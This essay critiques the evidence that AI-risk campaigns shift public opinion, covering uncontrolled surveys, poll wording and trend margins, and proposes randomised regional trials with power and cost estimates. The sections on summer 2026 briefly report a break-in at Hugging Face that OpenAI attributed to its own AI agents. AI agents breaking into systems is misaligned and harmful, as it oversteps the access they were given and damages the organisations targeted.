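A view count shows how many times a video started to play, but not whether it changed anyone's mind or how many viewers were already worried. A low count can still rule out success. ControlAI's own channel, with about 8,000 views in two years, can't have changed national opinion.

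Searches are slightly better evidence, because someone who types "AI extinction" into Google has at least become curious. Trippenbach and colleagues found that such searches stayed extremely low despite the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. These figures may understate interest after the 2023 statements, because they come from Google Trends, which shows searches relative to the busiest moment on the chart. One large spike can make earlier searches look close to zero.

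### Surveys before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, published some of the first studies of whether media coverage makes people aware of extinction risk from AI. The first, in December 2022, consisted of ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about AI, and then made the list again. The Observatory counted someone's awareness as raised if they added AI or moved it up the list. By this measure, awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

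The studies had no control group, so they can't show how much of this was persuasion. People who have just watched a video about AI will probably think of AI when asked the same question again, whether or not they believe the video. They may also guess what answer the researchers hope for. A control group would have answered the same questions twice and watched something unrelated in between. If 15% of that group had also moved AI up their lists, the effect of the coverage would be 25 points instead of 40, but nobody knows whether the right amount to subtract is 2 or 25 points.

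Another problem is that the Observatory counted a higher second estimate of extinction risk as an effect and a lower one as no effect. If a video did nothing, but a quarter of viewers happened to give a higher number the second time and a quarter a lower one, the video would seem to have worked on 25% of them. The rise in the average avoids this problem because random rises and falls cancel out, but it could still come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

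In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven more articles and videos. An item from The Economist raised awareness in 52% of participants and two from Fox News in around 30%. The Observatory thought trust in the outlets might explain the difference. With 50 people per item, the 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points. Comparing the best and worst of seven items also exaggerates the difference, and the items differed in length, content and speaker as well as outlet.

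Before-and-after surveys of live audiences have the same weakness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

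The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median rose 20 points when the middle person in the audience moved up one range. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer as before.

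The audience was also unrepresentative of the public. Almost half said they had already heard a great deal about the subject or were experts. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll. We can't tell from this talk how people who would never attend such an event would react to it.

The 15 people who said they had known only a little beforehand moved up the most, by 12 points on average, and none of them moved down. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, when someone who had just learned a lot might well decide that she had known little. Kestin and Soares warn that people may also have felt social pressure to give higher numbers. They calculate that their data are 3,734 times as likely if the audience tended to move upwards as if moves in either direction were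 equally likely. This makes chance a poor explanation for the rise, but it doesn't rule out social pressure. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk.

If more people want tickets to an event than there are seats, the organisers could measure its effect better, at little cost, by drawing lots for the tickets and surveying both the people who got one and the people who didn't.

### The rise in awareness

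The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to name three possible causes of extinction. It counts answers such as "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026.

The post gives a sample of 300 people, which can't be right for the whole series. The April 2023 study had 350 people. The December 2022 study had 500, some of them Dutch, and the 7% may include them. If the surveys of April 2024 and December 2025 each had 300 people, the margin of error on the rise between them is

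1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 300 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 300) ≈ 0.063

or about 6 points. The real rise was therefore probably between 3 and 15 points. The same calculation for each step gives:

| Period | Rise in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | 5 | ±4 |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | 3 | ±5 |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 9 | ±6 |
| December 2025 to 2026 | 10 | ±7 |

The rise from 7% to 34% is far too large to be chance. The claim in the post's title that "the curve is steepening" is much less certain, as its author partly concedes. The last two increases both depend on the December 2025 survey. If that survey came out a few points low by chance, the increase before it would look too small and the increase after it too large.

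These margins also apply only to a random sample of Americans, but the Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid surveys. One reader of its first study warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. If such a skew stays the same over time, it affects the 34% figure more than the trend.

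Readers of an earlier post by the Existential Risk Observatory objected that someone may know the argument about AI and still think three other dangers are more likely. The Observatory replied that few people have three other serious candidates in mind. But because the list has only three places, AI can also move up when another danger drops out. In December 2022 many people would have thought of a pandemic first, and some of them may since have stopped worrying about one.

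### Whether concern about losing control fell

The fall from 67% to 36% that the LessWrong post attributed to Seismic comes from a survey that is hard to trace. A campaign shouldn't repeat the numbers until somebody produces the survey.

The steady 60% that Trippenbach and colleagues reported is better supported, but the evidence that it held steady is still weak. They cite a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's own survey of June 2025, which covered the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Similar numbers from different populations don't show that anyone's opinion stayed the same. Trippenbach and colleagues also describe other polls as mixed. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans the same question about AI ending the human race, and found more of them concerned in June 2025 than in March.

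Small differences in wording could produce a fall as large as the one reported. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. Comparing the first figure from one year with the second from another would show a 35-point fall in concern, even if nobody had changed their mind. There is no evidence that this explains Seismic's supposed fall, but it's the first thing to check.

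When the same poll asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the two worries in the same order. A campaign could therefore truthfully report that three-quarters of Americans fear for human survival, while an industry group could just as truthfully report that only a third are mainly worried about AI acting by itself.

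Asking people to name a risk gives even lower figures. In April 2023, 12% of the Observatory's participants listed AI among three causes of extinction. That same month, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults and found that 4% thought AI was the single most likely cause.

Researchers can measure a trend only by asking the same question of the same kind of sample. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* noted in 2025 that such long-run data were scarce. Even an identically worded question may change in meaning over time, because GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* describes AI as a shifting concept. Someone asked about "AI" in 2022 may have pictured a film robot, but in 2026 she may picture the chatbot her employer makes her use.

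### The summer of 2026

A campaign that ran from February to September 2026 and surveyed people at both ends would probably find that they had become more aware of extinction risk, but it would be hard to attribute this to the campaign. The break-in at Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and calls from the heads of AI companies for a slower pace all came between the two surveys. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and this "rogue AI summer" may have caused the latest rise in its own series.

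Suppose a group advertised in one state, and the share of people there who named AI as an extinction risk rose from 24% to 36%. If the share in similar states without the advertisements rose from 24% to 34%, the campaign could account for at most two points of the 12-point rise. With samples of 300, a difference that small would be well within the margin of error.

Public opinion about AI also shifted more on some questions than on others. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. A campaign that used this question would have found little change over the summer, while one that used the Observatory's would have found a large rise.

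Repeated surveys can at least narrow down when opinion changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the same questions to about 1,300 American adults in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July, using a panel recruited by random sampling. The second round ended just before OpenAI revealed that its agents were behind the break-in, so that news can explain little of any change between the two rounds. A third round could show what changed afterwards. The AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times took place only after the incidents, so by itself it can't show what they changed.

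Even well-timed measurements can't fully separate the effects of the campaigns from those of the events. Protesters outside AI companies in September got attention partly because of the resignation, and the resignation may have worried more people because campaigners had explained the danger beforehand.

### Randomised trials and the climate yardstick

A randomised trial avoids this problem. If chance decides who sees an advertisement, both groups will have been exposed to the same news that summer, including the news about Hugging Face, so any difference between them too large to be chance comes from the advertisement.

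Such differences are usually small. In Voelkel's climate megastudy, the successful messages had effects of one to four points, about the same among Democrats and Republicans, and none of the ten messages increased donations to environmental causes. Before the main study, the researchers retested three highly cited strategies on 3,216 people and found only limited evidence that they persuaded anyone.

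Campaigners who claim to have raised concern about AI by 20 points should therefore expect disbelief. Opinions may be easier to change about AI than about climate change, since people have had less time to form them, but the Observatory's average of 40% is ten times the largest effect in the climate study. Although the two figures measure different things, some of the gap must come from the Observatory's lack of a control group.

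The effect on a whole state is smaller still. If a third of the state watches an advertisement and it changes the minds of 3% of those viewers, opinion in the state moves by one point. The difference between two ordinary polls of 1,000 people, one before and one after, has a margin of error of about four points, so the polls could not reliably detect that change.

A campaign also needs to measure an outcome that still has room to change. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans already support making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, so a campaign could raise that figure by at most 14 points. Making people more worried might not increase support. An earlier round of the research behind Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that people supported six policies, including an emergency "kill switch" and compulsory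 incident reporting, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. A campaign for a testing law may learn more by measuring how important people consider the issue, or whether they act on it, than by measuring how worried they are.

One weakness of survey trials is that they pay people to watch the advertisement. At home, the same people might skip it, or see one from Build American AI right afterward.

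### Regions and policy results

Comparing regions captures more of a campaign's effects, including those of the news stories and family arguments that follow an advertisement. Researchers used this kind of comparison to estimate that the "truth" anti-smoking advertisements accounted for 1.6 points of a 7.3-point fall in smoking. But campaigns usually choose regions for political reasons. FLI launched Protect What's Human in five states, and if concern later rose faster there than elsewhere, the reason may be that FLI had picked states where people were already turning against AI.

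Policy results matter most to campaigners and are the hardest to attribute to a particular campaign. Laws pass after years of work by many groups, and evaluators can't observe what would have happened without one of them. They can still look for evidence of influence, such as a lawmaker's account of which briefing changed her mind or a bill with wording copied from a group. If the same bill failed the year before, they can also ask what changed.

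A campaign's effect on lawmakers' behaviour is easier to test than its effect on laws. ControlAI already counts the briefed lawmakers who later speak out. It could choose 100 of 200 lawmakers at random to brief first, then count how many in each group had spoken out six months later, before briefing the rest. If ten of the briefed lawmakers had spoken out and two of the others, that would be fairly good evidence that the briefings work. Lawmakers talk to each other, so the test might understate the effect. Bergan's experiment with emails in New Hampshire also used random assignment, and it could measure votes.

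### A trial across matched regions

A group with a few million dollars could test a whole advertising campaign. It would choose 40 regions of about 200,000 adults each, far enough apart that local advertising in one doesn't reach another. It would sort them into 20 pairs with similar past votes, education levels and awareness of AI risk, and try not to pair a region where residents are fighting a data centre with one where they aren't. It would then toss a coin to choose which region in each pair gets the advertisements.

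The group should choose its main question before the campaign starts. The Observatory's question would suit a campaign about extinction, because most people still don't name AI in their answers. An outside researcher should register the plan publicly and do the analysis.

The group would survey the same people before the advertisements, in the week after they end, and three months later. The last survey matters because people forget. The Observatory didn't measure how long its effects lasted, though it cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. If 200 people in each region complete all three surveys, the trial has 8,000 participants. For each pair, the researcher takes the change in the region with advertisements and subtracts the change in the other. The margin of error on the average across all pairs is roughly

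2 × √((*d*² + *s*²) / *k*)

Here *k* is the number of pairs, *d* is how far two matched regions typically drift apart for unrelated reasons, and *s* is the sampling error within a pair. If about a third of people name AI at the start and mostly give consistent answers (a correlation of 0.6 between surveys), *s* is about 4.2 points. Assuming *d* is 2 points,

2 × √((2² + 4.2²) / 20) ≈ 2.1 points

The trial would then have roughly a four in five chance of distinguishing a three-point effect on opinion from random variation, and about a one in six chance of doing so for a one-point effect. If half of a three-point effect had faded by the last survey, the trial would probably miss what remained, so the group should report the range of plausible effects rather than announce that nothing lasted.

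Surveying more people can't make up for having too few regions. If the group surveyed all 8,000 people in a single pair of regions, the margin would still be about 4.4 points, because the two regions might have diverged even without the campaign. With only one pair, the researcher also couldn't tell how large that divergence was.

The three-point effect would be an average that includes people who never saw the advertisements, so the group would need to show the advertisements often. Ten showings per adult in 20 regions would cost $2 million at the 5 cents per showing assumed earlier. Some participants will drop out, so the group might recruit 12,000 people to keep 8,000. It would carry out about 30,000 interviews in all, which would cost $150,000 at an assumed $5 each. Small regions may not have enough people on online survey panels, and recruiting participants by post would cost considerably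 more.

To measure action, the last survey could end by offering everyone a real form for writing to their state legislator about AI, whether they want more rules or fewer. The form should be the same in both kinds of region and shouldn't mention a particular bill, which keeps a charity further from its lobbying limit. The researcher would count only the messages people actually send. If 2% of people in the comparison regions write, a trial this size could detect a rise to about 3%, though the rise would have to be slightly larger if regions differ much in how often people write. The donations in the climate study suggest that there may be no rise, and the group should promise in advance to publish that result too.

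Another break-in by AI agents during the trial wouldn't ruin it, since people in both sets of regions would hear about it. The news might make the advertisements more persuasive or draw attention away from them, so the result would apply best to periods with similar news. People will also share the advertisements online between regions, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one. If the advertisements work, the group can then run them in the other 20 regions.
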